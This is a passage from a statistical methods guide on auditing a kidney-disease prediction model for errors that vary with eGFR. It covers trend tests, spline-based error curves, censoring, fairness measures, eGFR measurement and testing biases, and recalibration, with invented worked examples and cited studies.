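Splitting a variable into two groups also hides any curve in its relationship with the outcome. In *Dealing with continuous variables and modelling non-linear associations in healthcare data* (2025), Lopez-Ayala, Riley and colleagues analysed 501 patients with meningitis. When they split glucose in the spinal fluid at its median of 62 mg/dL, the odds of bacterial meningitis were lower above the cut. A smooth curve showed the lowest odds at about 75 mg/dL and higher odds on both sides.

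The loss of power depends on the number of groups. Altman and Royston estimate that splitting at the median loses as much power as discarding a third of the data, or 333 of the auditor's 1,000 records. For a normally distributed variable with a weak straight-line effect, two equal groups keep about 64% of the information, three keep 79% and five keep 90%. Using more groups recovers most of the loss, but each group needs its own estimate. Lopez-Ayala and colleagues note that six groups use five degrees of freedom, while a suitable smooth curve needs only two.

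### A test for trend

The simplest improvement keeps the bands and uses their order. The auditor gives each band a score and checks whether the errors rise or fall with it:

| Initial eGFR | Score | Observed minus expected outcomes | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–74 | 1 | 10 | 37.5 |
| 75–89 | 2 | −4 | 27.0 |
| 90 or more | 3 | −6 | 9.8 |

The variance for each band is its number of patients multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the band's average predicted risk. This slightly overstates the variance when predictions differ within a band. Multiplying each error by its score and adding the results gives 10 − 8 − 18 = −16.

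To find the standard error, the auditor first calculates the average score, weighted by the variances, which is 1.63. The auditor then multiplies each band's variance by the squared distance of its score from 1.63 and adds the results. This gives the variance of the total, 37.0, so the standard error is 6.1 and z is −2.6, with a p-value of about 0.009. The model's error changes with eGFR, although none of the three bands showed a significant error by itself.

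The exact scores matter little here. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, a methods review, lists 1, 2 and 4 as another possible choice, and these scores also give a z of −2.6. The assumption of a steady trend matters more. If the three errors had been 6, −12 and 6, the total would have been zero and the test would have missed them.

In a small audit, the test can also miss an error that changes steadily with eGFR. With typical eGFR values of 67, 82 and 100 in the three bands, this audit had an 80% chance of detecting a trend only if the ratio of actual to predicted odds changed by a factor of about 2.4 over 30 units of eGFR.

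### Fitting a curve to the errors

To drop the bands altogether, the auditor fits this logistic regression to the audit data:

logit P(outcome) = logit(predicted risk) + f(eGFR)

The logit is the log odds. The first term on the right is an offset, meaning that the analyst fixes its coefficient at 1 instead of estimating it. The function f is a smooth curve that shows how far the actual log odds lie above or below the predicted ones at each eGFR. If the model is right on average at every eGFR, f is zero everywhere.

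When f is a constant, it is the calibration intercept, which *Validation of a Bayesian Learning Model* (2023) estimated in the same way for a model of cannabis use disorder. Feng and colleagues base their search for miscalibrated groups on the same equation, but replace f with a function learned from many variables. An ordinary calibration curve, such as the one in *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025), models the log odds of the outcome as a smooth function of the predicted risk and includes no other patient characteristics.

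A common choice for f is a restricted cubic spline. It joins cubic curves at points called knots and is a straight line beyond the outermost knots. With knots at k₁, k₂ and k₃, the curve at an eGFR of e is:

f(e) = a + b × e + c × s(e)

s(e) = (e − k₁)₊³ − (e − k₂)₊³ × (k₃ − k₁)/(k₃ − k₂) + (e − k₃)₊³ × (k₂ − k₁)/(k₃ − k₂)

The subscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero. Statistical software calculates s automatically, so the audit takes only a few steps:

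1. Take patients who were not in the training data, with their predicted risks, eGFR values and outcomes.
2. Convert each predicted risk to log odds. A random forest can predict a risk of exactly 0 or 1, for which the log odds are infinite, so the protocol should state a replacement such as 0.001 or 0.999.
3. Fit the regression with the log odds as the offset, estimating a, b and c.
4. Calculate the log-likelihood of the outcomes twice, once under the fitted model and once under the original predictions. Double the difference and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A value above 7.81 is significant at the 5% level.
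5. Test b and c alone, with two degrees of freedom, to check whether the error varies with eGFR. A model that underestimates everyone's odds equally fails the test in step 4 but passes this one.
6. Plot f against eGFR with its confidence interval.

The chi-squared distribution may be a poor approximation when there are few cases. The auditor can then find the limit by simulation instead, as Feng and colleagues do in their test.

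Fixing the offset's coefficient at 1 is essential because predicted risk and eGFR are strongly related, and a free coefficient could absorb much of the error the auditor is looking for. The fitted curve would then show only whether eGFR adds information after a general correction of the predictions.

### Reading the curve as risks

Adding f to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^f. The effect on a risk therefore depends on where the risk starts:

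| f | Actual risk when the model predicts 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 15.5% | 29.2% |
| 0.25 | 6.3% | 12.5% | 24.3% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| −0.7 | 2.5% | 5.2% | 11.0% |

If everyone in a band had the same predicted risk, f in the three-band audit would fall from about 0.25 in the lowest band to −0.9 in the highest.

The protocol's O/E limits of 0.80 and 1.25 also apply to the plot. For a patient whose actual risk is 10%, they correspond to f values of about −0.25 and 0.25. The auditor can draw horizontal lines at those values and judge the curve's interval against them, as with the O/E ratio. The lines match the O/E limits less closely at risks far from the threshold.

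Feng and colleagues build a tolerance into the test. To test for underestimation of more than two percentage points, the auditor adds 0.02 to every predicted risk before fitting the model. A curve significantly above zero then shows an error larger than the tolerance.

A model with a flat curve can still be wrong for some groups of patients. At any one eGFR, f averages over everyone with that value, so overestimates for patients with diabetes could cancel underestimates for patients without it. Kelly and Smyth (2022) proved in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* that the confidence a two-class model attaches to its classifications can have an average error of zero along a variable such as eGFR and close to 25 percentage points along the confidence score itself. The reverse is also possible, so an auditor needs both the eGFR curve and the ordinary calibration plot.

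Some statisticians would consider the calibration plot sufficient. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) describes an argument that the final standard should be correct average risks at each level of predicted risk, and that accuracy for every combination of characteristics is not strictly desirable. Checking predictions across the range of eGFR requires much less than accuracy for every combination, because it adds only one variable, specified in advance.

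### Separate curves for women and men

A single curve can be flat because errors in women and men cancel at each eGFR. To find such errors, the auditor adds a second curve for women:

logit P(outcome) = logit(predicted risk) + f(eGFR) + W × g(eGFR)

W is again 1 for women and 0 for men. The men's curve is f and the women's is f + g, so g is the difference between them. If f and g are both three-knot splines, the test of whether g is zero everywhere has three degrees of freedom.

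The overall curve is flat for the invented model that passed by sex and by eGFR band but was wrong in every combination of the two. The women's curve, however, rises from −0.81 at low eGFR to 0.54 at high eGFR, while the men's falls from 0.54 to −0.81. A test of whether the trend along eGFR differs by sex gives a z of 5 (p about 0.0000006). This p-value is far smaller than the 0.00005 from a general test of the four groups because the trend test checks only for this pattern.

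With equal numbers of women and men, the standard error of the difference between their trends is twice that of the overall trend, so detecting a difference takes four times as many patients as detecting an overall trend of the same size. In an audit like the three-band example, the women's and men's errors would have to diverge by a factor of more than five in the odds over 30 units of eGFR to be detected. A non-significant g from a few hundred patients of each sex is therefore weak evidence that the model's errors follow the same trend in both.

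As in any comparison between the sexes, the auditor should give the difference, g, its own interval.

### Where to put the knots

Software usually places three knots at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. In *Non-linear relationships in clinical research*, a guide for kidney researchers, Chesnaye, van Diepen and colleagues (2024) write that the number of knots generally matters more than their positions. Collins and colleagues consider three to five knots enough for most purposes.

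The default positions could be a poor choice for the Emirati cohort. Its mean eGFR was 98 with a standard deviation of 18.5, so if the values were roughly normal, the first knot would fall at about 74. The curve would then be a straight line from 60 to 74 and couldn't show an error confined to the first few units above 60, where the two missed patients were. An auditor with enough cases could put a knot at 65 instead. Clinical reasons can justify such a choice, as in a quality-of-life study described by Chesnaye and colleagues, which had knots at the start of dialysis and six months before and after it.

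Three knots also limit a restricted spline to bending in one direction, so it can form a U but not an S. The curve needs at least four knots to show that a model underestimates risk near an eGFR of 60, is accurate in the middle of the range, and overestimates risk above 110.

Every extra knot makes it easier for the curve to follow noise. Lopez-Ayala and colleagues find that fitting a curve when the true relationship is a straight line usually causes only slight overfitting, but that the error can grow when there are few cases. A generalised additive model removes some of the choice about knots by starting with a flexible curve and penalising its bends. The size of the penalty is estimated from the data. The protocol should specify which method the auditor will use. Trying several sets of knots and reporting the most striking curve is as misleading as searching for the best cut point.

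The straight tails of a restricted spline make it more stable at the edges, where there are few patients, but their straightness is an assumption. One mistyped eGFR of 240 could tilt the whole upper tail. The plot should show where patients and cases fall along its horizontal axis and should not extend beyond them.

### Intervals and averages

To get a bootstrap interval for the curve, the auditor refits it with the same knots to perhaps 1,000 resamples of the patients.

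This interval is pointwise, with 95% coverage at each eGFR separately. The chance that it excludes zero somewhere is higher than 5% even for a perfect model, so the auditor should rely on the overall test before interpreting any stretch of the curve. Alternatively, a wider band can cover the whole curve at once. With three coefficients, extending the band 2.8 standard errors either way is enough, compared with 1.96 for a pointwise interval.

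The curve can be summarized in one number, such as the average absolute gap between observed and predicted risk. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, show that such averages tend to be too high. Chance moves the estimated error above or below its true value, but taking absolute values makes every negative error positive. If the true error is zero, the absolute value of the estimate is still about 0.8 standard errors on average.

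The bias is larger in smaller groups, so it can create a false difference between a small group and a larger one. Suppose a perfect model has a standard error of 3 percentage points along the women's curve and 1.5 along the men's. The average absolute error will be about 2.4 points in women and 1.2 in men, so the model will seem twice as inaccurate for women.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose several corrections. The one that removed the most bias in their tests shrinks the whole curve by a single factor, chosen so that if the shrunken curve were the true one, the expected average would equal the observed average. This correction could make the estimates slightly less accurate when there was little bias to remove. They developed the corrections for ordinary calibration curves, but the calculation requires only an estimated error and its standard error at each point, so it should also work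 for a curve of errors across eGFR.

### Incomplete follow-up and deaths

The regression requires data on whether each patient had the outcome within the prediction period, such as five years. Some patients leave the hospital's care before then. Dropping them can distort the curve, because it removes patients who left without kidney failure but keeps a patient who developed it in the second year and would have moved away in the third.

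One solution is to weight the patients whose outcomes are known. If 20% of similar patients have left by five years, each patient who is still under observation and well at five years gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. A patient with an earlier outcome gets a weight based on the share still under observation when the outcome occurred. The method assumes that the patients who left would have fared like similar patients who stayed. If people with a low eGFR transfer to other hospitals more often, the weights have to account for eGFR.

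Another solution replaces each outcome with a pseudo-value, calculated from the estimated risk in the whole sample (R) and the risk after leaving out patient i (R₋ᵢ):

Pseudo-value = n × R − (n − 1) × R₋ᵢ

The auditor then fits the curve to these values with the same offset. The ordinary likelihood test is not valid with either method, so the auditor should test the coefficients using standard errors from a bootstrap that recalculates the weights or pseudo-values in each resample.

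*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied weighting to simulated data in which every predicted risk was correct. Two versions gave ratios of predicted to observed risk of 0.987 and 0.991, with average absolute errors along the calibration curves of 0.006 and 0.003. These results are reassuring about false alarms, but they don't measure the power to detect a real error.

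Censoring deaths inflates the observed risk along the curve, as it does within bands. For a model that predicts the actual chance of kidney failure, a patient who dies first has a known outcome of no kidney failure. The auditor gives that patient a weight like any other, or calculates R with a method that counts death as a competing event. Walker and colleagues found O/E ratios as high as 2.18 for the Kidney Failure Risk Equation when they ignored competing deaths. Because death rates vary with eGFR, censoring deaths can also tilt the curve.

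### Plotting observed minus predicted risk

A simpler plot shows the average of the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk at each eGFR, which is how Neher and Wolfson define local miscalibration. Each individual difference is either a little below zero or far above it, which makes the raw points unreadable on a graph, so the analyst draws a smooth curve through them. The result is in percentage points, which doctors find easier to understand than log odds, and the method also works when predictions are exactly 0 or 1.

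The two scales can rank errors differently. In the three-band audit, the lowest band has the largest error in percentage points, but the highest band has the largest error in log odds. A large proportional error at low risk can therefore be almost invisible on a plot in percentage points.

Kelly and Smyth used a similar plot to examine a neural network that detects cardiovascular disease, using a test set of 15,000 patients. The network's ordinary calibration plot was almost perfect, with an average error of 0.74 percentage points. But the plot against age showed that the network was underconfident by five percentage points or more in younger patients and clearly overconfident in older ones.

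Their plot compares the model's confidence in its classifications with how often they are right, which suits many machine-learning tasks but can mislead in medicine. Suppose half the patients at some eGFR have a predicted risk of 30% and an actual risk of 40%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 70% and an actual risk of 80%. The model classifies the first half as healthy and the second as ill, with 70% confidence in both cases. It is right for 60% of the first half and 80% of the second, or 70% overall. The plot therefore shows no error, although the model underestimated every patient's risk by 10 percentage points. An auditor of a clinical model should plot predicted risk against observed risk instead.

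### ROC curves that depend on eGFR

Statisticians have also developed ROC curves that change with a patient characteristic. The AUC at an eGFR of 70, for example, is the probability that the model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it when both have an eGFR of 70. In the simplest method, the analyst models how the average score changes with eGFR in each of the two groups. If scores follow normal distributions, the result is:

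AUC(e) = Φ([μ₁(e) − μ₀(e)]/√(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores at an eGFR of e in patients with and without the outcome, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

*ROCnReg* (2020) describes a free program that does this calculation and offers methods with weaker assumptions. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) includes example code that plots the AUC against age from 20 to 70, with separate lines and confidence limits for women and men. The same layout would suit eGFR. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) reviews these methods along with the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which averages the curves for different covariate values into one. An auditor can use the adjusted curve to measure how well a model ranks patients with similar kidney function, but it doesn't show how that ability changes with eGFR.

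None of these curves can show the error that f measures, because at a given eGFR f changes everyone's log odds by the same amount without changing their ranking. A low AUC may also mean only that the patients have similar risks, as it may within bands. Where the outcome is rare, as it was above an eGFR of 100 in the Emirati clinics, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about patients at other eGFR values.

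### Fairness measures for continuous attributes

Researchers in machine learning have proposed fairness measures for attributes such as age that take many values. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, used the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) coefficient, which is the highest correlation that any transformation of two variables can produce:

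HGR(U, V) = maximum over g and h of the correlation between g(U) and h(V)

It is zero only if the two variables are independent, so it can detect curved relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (2020) explains how to use it to measure demographic parity, with the predictions as U and the sensitive attribute as V.

Applied to eGFR, this measure would penalise a kidney model for giving different predictions at different levels of kidney function. Like a partial dependence plot, it uses predictions but no outcomes, so it can't show whether the model responds correctly to eGFR. Matos and colleagues allow such a measure where outcomes are doubtful, but even then, predictions of kidney disease should depend on kidney function.

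Some versions use outcomes, such as the one in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022), which extends equalised odds to continuous attributes. It requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome. A kidney model that predicted every patient's risk correctly would usually fail this test too, because among the patients who develop CKD, those who started with a low eGFR would have higher predicted risks.

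Applying the coefficient to the prediction errors does not solve the problem either. Even in a perfect model, the errors vary more where risk is close to 50% than where it is close to zero. The errors therefore depend on eGFR, and the coefficient is above zero even though the average error is zero at every eGFR.

*Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023) identifies two further defects. If every patient has a different eGFR, an unrestricted transformation can match each value to that patient's prediction and produce a perfect correlation. The coefficient also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Predictions that rise from 10.0% to 10.1% as eGFR falls can score as badly as predictions that rise from 1% to 60%.

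The pricing paper also used FairQuant, a measure that sorts people into 50 equal groups by the attribute. In the Emirati cohort, each group would have about ten patients and roughly one case of CKD.

### The case for bands

Bands are common in medicine despite these statistical objections. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a systematic review, found that 67 of 118 studies had categorised at least one continuous predictor, and that 56 of those 67 gave no reason. Fairness researchers often use bands for algorithmic convenience, according to *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025).

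*Use of generalised additive models to categorise continuous variables in clinical prediction* makes a better case for categories, arguing that they reflect how doctors think and make decisions. A doctor can also check by hand that a category had 60 outcomes when the model predicted 50, but has to trust a statistician to fit a spline. Altman and Royston oppose using categories in analysis but accept that categories can help in tables.

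Much of the evidence against categories also concerns building models rather than auditing them. A model that puts eGFR into bands changes a patient's predicted risk when their eGFR moves from 74 to 75, but not when it falls from 89 to 75. In the hip fracture study, models that split their predictors at the median had a concordance index about 0.1 lower than models that kept them continuous. An audit doesn't change anyone's prediction, so using bands there only reduces statistical power and hides detail.

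Bands can be more accurate than a smooth curve when care changes abruptly at a particular eGFR. Lopez-Ayala and colleagues argue that sudden jumps are rare in nature but occur where rules create them. If a hospital starts a protective drug whenever eGFR falls below 45, outcomes may differ sharply between patients at 44 and 46. A smooth curve would spread that jump over a wide range, while a band boundary at 45 would keep it visible. An auditor who knows of such a rule can also add a step to the curve at that value.

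For most audits, the protocol should base the verdict on the curve and its test, and use a few clinical bands to present the results. If the curve and the bands seem to conflict, the auditor should first check whether a band combines errors in opposite directions, or whether the curve's shape depends on a few patients at the edge of the range.

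## Finding the cause of an eGFR-related error and correcting it

In the invented audit of 1,000 patients, the model predicted a lower risk than the hospital's records showed for patients with an initial eGFR of 60 to 74, and a higher risk for those at 90 or above. Either the predictions or the records could be wrong. Recalibrating a model to match faulty records makes its predictions worse, so the auditor needs to look for the cause before anyone picks a remedy.

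### Why the pattern is not enough

Pfohl and colleagues, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the same gap between groups can mean different things depending on how the data arose. In some data, the groups differ in their characteristics, but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in either group. A correct model is then calibrated in both groups, but its AUC and sensitivity can still differ between them. In other data, the same characteristics carry a higher risk in one group than in the other, so a model without information about group membership is miscalibrated.

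When a model's inputs include eGFR, they determine each patient's eGFR band. The best possible predictions from those inputs would therefore be calibrated in every band, at least for patients whose records resemble the training data. An error in one band means that the model learned the relationship between eGFR and the outcome poorly, or that the audit data differ from the training data in their patients, laboratory tests or outcome definition. To distinguish these causes, the auditor can plot the eGFR error curve for patients whom the developer held out from the original dataset. If the curve is flat for those patients but not for patients at the new hospital, the datasets probably differ.

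Testing a model on a second dataset does not reveal a flaw that both datasets share. If two hospitals both overlook kidney disease in women, a model trained on one hospital's records will look accurate on the other's. Pfohl and colleagues warn that nobody can detect this kind of error from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose. It helps to write down who orders each test, for which patients and why. This record also helps auditors judge whether it matters that some patients are missing from the data. A correct model remains correct for the missing patients if inclusion depends only on the model's inputs, but generally not if inclusion depends on the outcome.

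They propose a controlled evaluation for gaps in AUC or sensitivity. To compare women with the whole population, the auditor weights every patient by the probability that someone with that predicted risk is a woman. The weighted population then has the same distribution of predicted risks as the women. If the gap disappears, the difference in distributions explains it. If it remains, women have different outcomes from other patients with the same predicted risk. A badly fitted model can pass this check, so the auditor still needs the calibration curves.

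### Errors in eGFR itself

An eGFR error that is the same for every patient does little harm to a prediction model. If a laboratory's readings were always 5% too low, the model would learn the risks that go with the readings as reported. The error harms predictions when it differs between patients or changes after training.

Muscle mass is a common reason that eGFR error differs between patients. Suppose a man of 75 has lost muscle and makes 20% less creatinine than the equation assumes. His eGFR will be 31% too high, so a true GFR of 55 appears as 72, and the model underestimates his risk. A muscular woman tends to get an eGFR that is too low. The equation's sex constants cannot prevent these errors because they describe the average woman and the average man.

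In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026) used injected iohexol to measure the filtration rate of 1,167 adults in England and compared it with the estimates. All participants had an earlier eGFR between 30 and 59.

| CKD-EPI equation | Average error | Standard deviation of errors | Estimates within 30% of the measured rate |
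|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, 2009 | −2.5 | 9.1 | 90.2% |
| Creatinine, 2021 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 88.0% |
| Cystatin C | −3.4 | 9.1 | 89.5% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, 2021 | −1.1 | 7.6 | 94.9% |

Even when nine out of ten estimates are within 30% of the measured rate, errors for individual patients can be large. For a patient with a measured rate of 59, one estimate in ten falls outside the range from 41 to 77. In the study, 211 participants (18%) turned out to have a measured rate of 60 or more.

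The creatinine equations tended to overestimate low filtration rates and underestimate higher ones. Part of this pattern probably comes from the study's design. People could join only if their eGFR was below 60, so most participants with a measured rate of 80 had an eGFR that was too low.

The combined equations were equally accurate in women and men. Among the European EKFC equations, the creatinine version was less accurate in men and the cystatin C version was less accurate in women, but Lamb and colleagues had too few participants to confirm differences between subgroups.

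Adding cystatin C may not help as much in people with healthier kidneys, who are most of the people a model that predicts new CKD is used on. In *Measuring or estimating glomerular filtration rate in potential kidney donors*, the 2021 combined equation overestimated the measured rate by an average of 13.9 units, and only 78.5% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured rate. The EKFC combined equation did better, with an average error of 5.2 units and 93.5% of estimates within 30%.

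If measurement is the cause, the prediction error should follow the disagreement between creatinine and cystatin C more closely than it follows eGFR. The auditor can measure cystatin C in stored blood from patients whose outcomes are known, then group them by the ratio of the two eGFR estimates. Large disagreements are common enough to study. *Cystatin C and creatinine-based eGFR levels and their correlation to long-term morbidity* reported differences of more than 30% in 19% of its older adults. An O/E ratio well above 1 where cystatin C gives a much lower eGFR, and near 1 elsewhere, would suggest that the creatinine-based eGFR is causing the error. This would not be conclusive, because smoking and steroid treatment affect cystatin C and may also affect a patient's risk.

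The auditor should also list the dates on which the laboratory changed its equation or equipment. Lamb and colleagues found that their cystatin C test read too high. Correcting it raised the share of cystatin C estimates within 30% of measured GFR from 72.5% to 89.5%, a larger difference than between any two equations in the table.

### An outcome measured with the same test

A model of new CKD uses eGFR to predict whether a later eGFR will be below 60. Some patients will cross that limit without any change in their kidneys. In *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2022), Thöni, Keller and colleagues pooled 37 studies and found that creatinine typically varies by about 5% around a person's own average. With a laboratory error of 1.1%, that makes eGFR vary by about 6%, or nearly 4 units at an eGFR of 61.

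Suppose a patient's usual eGFR, the average over many readings, never changes. The hospital tests the patient once a year for five years and repeats any low result after three months. The table gives the chance that the patient ends up with a record of CKD under each of three definitions.

| Usual eGFR | Chance that one reading is below 60 | One low reading | Low reading and one confirming test | Low reading and two confirming tests |
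|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 71% | Over 99% | 97% | 89% |
| 61 | 39% | 92% | 57% | 27% |
| 65 | 10% | 40% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 70 | Under 1% | 3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A single confirming test removes most of the false cases among patients with a usual eGFR of 65, but fewer than half among those with a usual eGFR of 61. The calculation assumes that each reading varies independently, which is simpler than what happens in ordinary care. In *Presence of early CKD-related metabolic complications predict progression of stage 3 CKD*, eGFR varied by 14% within patients, including some real change. With that much variation, a patient with a usual eGFR of 70 would have a 14% chance of a low reading at each test.

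Some patients with a usual eGFR of 58 enter the study as free of CKD, because about 29% of their readings are 60 or more. Their next readings tend to fall back towards 58, which looks like new disease. This is regression to the mean, and confirming tests at the end cannot remove it. Requiring two normal readings at the start would admit only about 8% of these patients.

This could partly explain why Nguycharoen's model missed a man with an initial eGFR of 60.1. If that was his usual level, each later reading had about an even chance of being below 60, regardless of how smoking and blood pressure affected his kidneys.

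The choice of definition makes a large difference in real data. In *10-Year Change in the Laboratory-Based Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease*, the cumulative incidence in a Brazilian heart hospital fell from 22% to 12% when the researchers required at least two low readings. A model that predicted the 22% perfectly would have an O/E ratio of about 0.55 under the stricter definition. *Results and lessons from the Spironolactone To Prevent Cardiovascular Events* reports that 40% of British patients with a recorded eGFR of 30 to 59 were above 60 when researchers retested them for a trial.

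Random variation does not explain every crossing of the eGFR limit of 60. *CKD classification based on estimated GFR over three years* (Weiner, Krassilnikova and colleagues, 2009) compared two readings from 18,066 Americans. Of the 1,169 who started below 60, 24% were at or above it three years later. But the 972 who fell below 60 had started at an average of 72, too far above the limit for random variation to explain most of their crossings.

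Errors caused by random variation in eGFR cluster within a few units of 60 and shrink when the outcome is defined more strictly. The auditor checks for this pattern by recalculating the error curve with the outcome defined as one low reading, then as two low readings at least 90 days apart, and then with an added requirement that eGFR fall by at least 25%. Random variation alone would produce a fall that large in only about one in 2,000 pairs of readings. It also makes sense to discard readings taken during acute kidney injury, as *The Impact of Non-AKI eGFR Variability on CKD Progression* does.

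*Five-Year Cardiorenal Outcomes and Longitudinal Chronic Kidney Disease Screening* argues that requiring two readings, rather than accepting one, can undercount CKD in health records and does not reflect routine practice. In the British records used in *An ontological approach to identifying cases of chronic kidney disease*, only about half of all patients had two creatinine results at least 90 days apart. Requiring two readings therefore reduces false cases but can miss real ones, particularly in groups that doctors test less often.

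### Less testing and later diagnosis

Doctors are more likely to test the patients they worry about, so outcomes in other patients can go unrecorded. In the invented audit, the highest eGFR band had 10 expected outcomes and 4 observed. If only 200 of its 500 patients had another creatinine test during follow-up, and those 200 were typical of the band, about 4 cases would have been recorded even if the model's predictions were correct. The apparent overestimate would come entirely from missing tests.

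In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated how testing affects the diagnosis of CKD in 123,460 people in UK Biobank. Their hidden Markov model assumes that everyone has no CKD, early CKD or late CKD, and that the stage is unknown unless a urine albumin test or a diagnosis reveals it. In each six-month period, a person can move to a later stage but not back. They estimated the rates of disease and testing that best fit the recorded results. The model can separate the two partly because people who have few tests tend to have more advanced disease when doctors find it.

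Diabetes multiplied the odds of being tested by 10.4, and being a woman multiplied them by 0.69. A 2% chance of being tested in a six-month period would rise to about 17% in people with diabetes, or fall to 1.4% in women. The model estimated that, after five years, doctors had diagnosed 58% of the people who had CKD, and 80% of those who also had diabetes.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then estimated who would have had a diagnosis if doctors had tested everyone at the rate of a closely monitored reference group. Against those outcomes, an ordinary prediction model had an O/E ratio of 1.55 in people without diabetes and 1.13 in people with it. Leaving out sex, ethnicity and deprivation made no difference. Training on the corrected outcomes brought both ratios to 1.01.

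That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same hidden Markov model supplied the outcomes for both training and testing. The simulations are more informative because their true outcomes were known. In the less-tested group, the correction improved the O/E ratio from 1.34 to 1.01 when its assumptions held. The corrected ratio was still 1.20 when tests missed some cases, and it overshot to 0.90 when the disease progressed faster in that group.

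Besides counting follow-up tests, as the protocol requires, an auditor without such a model can compare how advanced the disease was at diagnosis in each eGFR band and sex. Restricting the audit to patients tested every year is quick but selects people whom doctors already suspected of having the disease. Inviting a random sample of untested patients for a blood test takes longer but gives a much clearer answer.

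### Patients without the laboratory value

A patient with no recorded eGFR or urine albumin usually drops out of the audit, because the model cannot make a prediction. *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (Delord, 2026) uses the example of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which needs urine albumin. A review of 59 studies found that only 47% of patients with CKD had a urine albumin test, while 81% had eGFR monitoring.

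Doctors may order the albumin test because eGFR is low or because something else about the patient worries them. Patients with a good eGFR who still get the test therefore tend to be sicker than those who don't. This is called collider bias, where two causes of the same event become related when we look only at cases where the event happened.

In the next example, half the patients in each group have severe disease, which triples their risk but does not appear in the records. Doctors test all the patients with severe disease and 80% of the others when eGFR is low, but only 60% of those with severe disease and 20% of the others when it is high. The model predicts a risk of 20% for patients with low eGFR and 10% for those with high eGFR, which is correct for each group as a whole.

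| | Low eGFR | High eGFR |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outcomes in all patients | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Patients tested | 900 | 400 |
| Outcomes in tested patients | 190 (21%) | 50 (12.5%) |
| O/E ratio in tested patients | 1.06 | 1.25 |

In an audit of the tested patients, the model would appear to underestimate risk at high eGFR. A developer who trained a model on these patients would also underestimate the effect of eGFR, because risk differs by a factor of 1.7 between the tested groups but by a factor of 2 in reality. Delord's paper is an argument about mechanisms and does not measure how large the distortion is in real data.

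The outcomes of untested patients are often on record even though their albumin is not, so the auditor can compare outcomes in patients with and without an albumin test at the same eGFR, age and sex. A clear difference means that the tested patients do not represent the rest. Weighting each tested patient by the inverse of their chance of being tested can correct for reasons for testing that appear in the records, such as diabetes, but not for unrecorded reasons, such as a doctor's worry about a patient.

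Requiring complete blood tests can exclude most of a hospital's patients. *From prediction to practice* (Watson, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) developed models to predict kidney and liver problems during chemotherapy. This requirement reduced the sample at one of its three hospitals from 530 patients to 144.

### The wrong curve or too few patients

The error may come from the model itself. A single linear term for eGFR in a logistic regression assumes that each one-unit drop in eGFR multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor. If the odds rise faster near 60, the model will underestimate risk there and probably at the top of the eGFR range, and overestimate it in between. These errors will be present even in the training data.

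A bend that appears in both the training data and the new data therefore suggests that the model uses the wrong shape for eGFR. The auditor can confirm this by adding a spline for eGFR to the original model and checking whether the fit improves in held-out patients. The invented audit has a steady trend rather than a bend. An ordinary logistic regression with an eGFR term could not show such a trend in its own training data. A random forest or a penalised regression could, because both tend to pull extreme predictions towards the average.

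Predictions are unstable in an eGFR range with too few training patients. Auditors can check for this by refitting the model to bootstrap samples of the training data. If the predicted risk for a patient with an eGFR of 62 varies from 20% to 50% across the refitted models, the model's predictions for such patients are unreliable. Auditors can also run this check separately for women and men.

Several causes can operate at once, so a program that reports only one can mislead. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic that attributed a gap either to the model or to faulty outcome records. It was right in all 144 simulated cases with at most one cause. When both causes were present, it attributed the gap to the model in 21 runs and to the records in 27. When they set it to check the wrong inputs, it missed the model's error in all 48 runs, and in 36 of those it reported no material disparity. An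 auditor should run every feasible check, even after one finds a plausible cause.

### Recalibration

If the records are sound, the least intrusive remedy is to adjust the model's output. Overall recalibration uses one formula for everybody:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

As long as b is positive, the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same. This correction suits a model whose predictions are wrong to a similar degree for all patients, which can happen after oversampling with SMOTE. It would barely improve the invented model, whose overall O/E ratio is already 1.00.

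Recalibration along eGFR adds the fitted error curve to each patient's log odds:

logit(new risk) = logit(old risk) + f(eGFR)

In the invented audit, f is about 0.25 in the lowest band and −0.16 in the middle one. For a patient with an eGFR of 65, the predicted risk rises from 9% to about 11%, which crosses the 10% threshold for referral. Another patient, with an eGFR of 82, drops from 11% to 9.5% and is no longer referred, so the hospital should expect questions from that patient's doctor.

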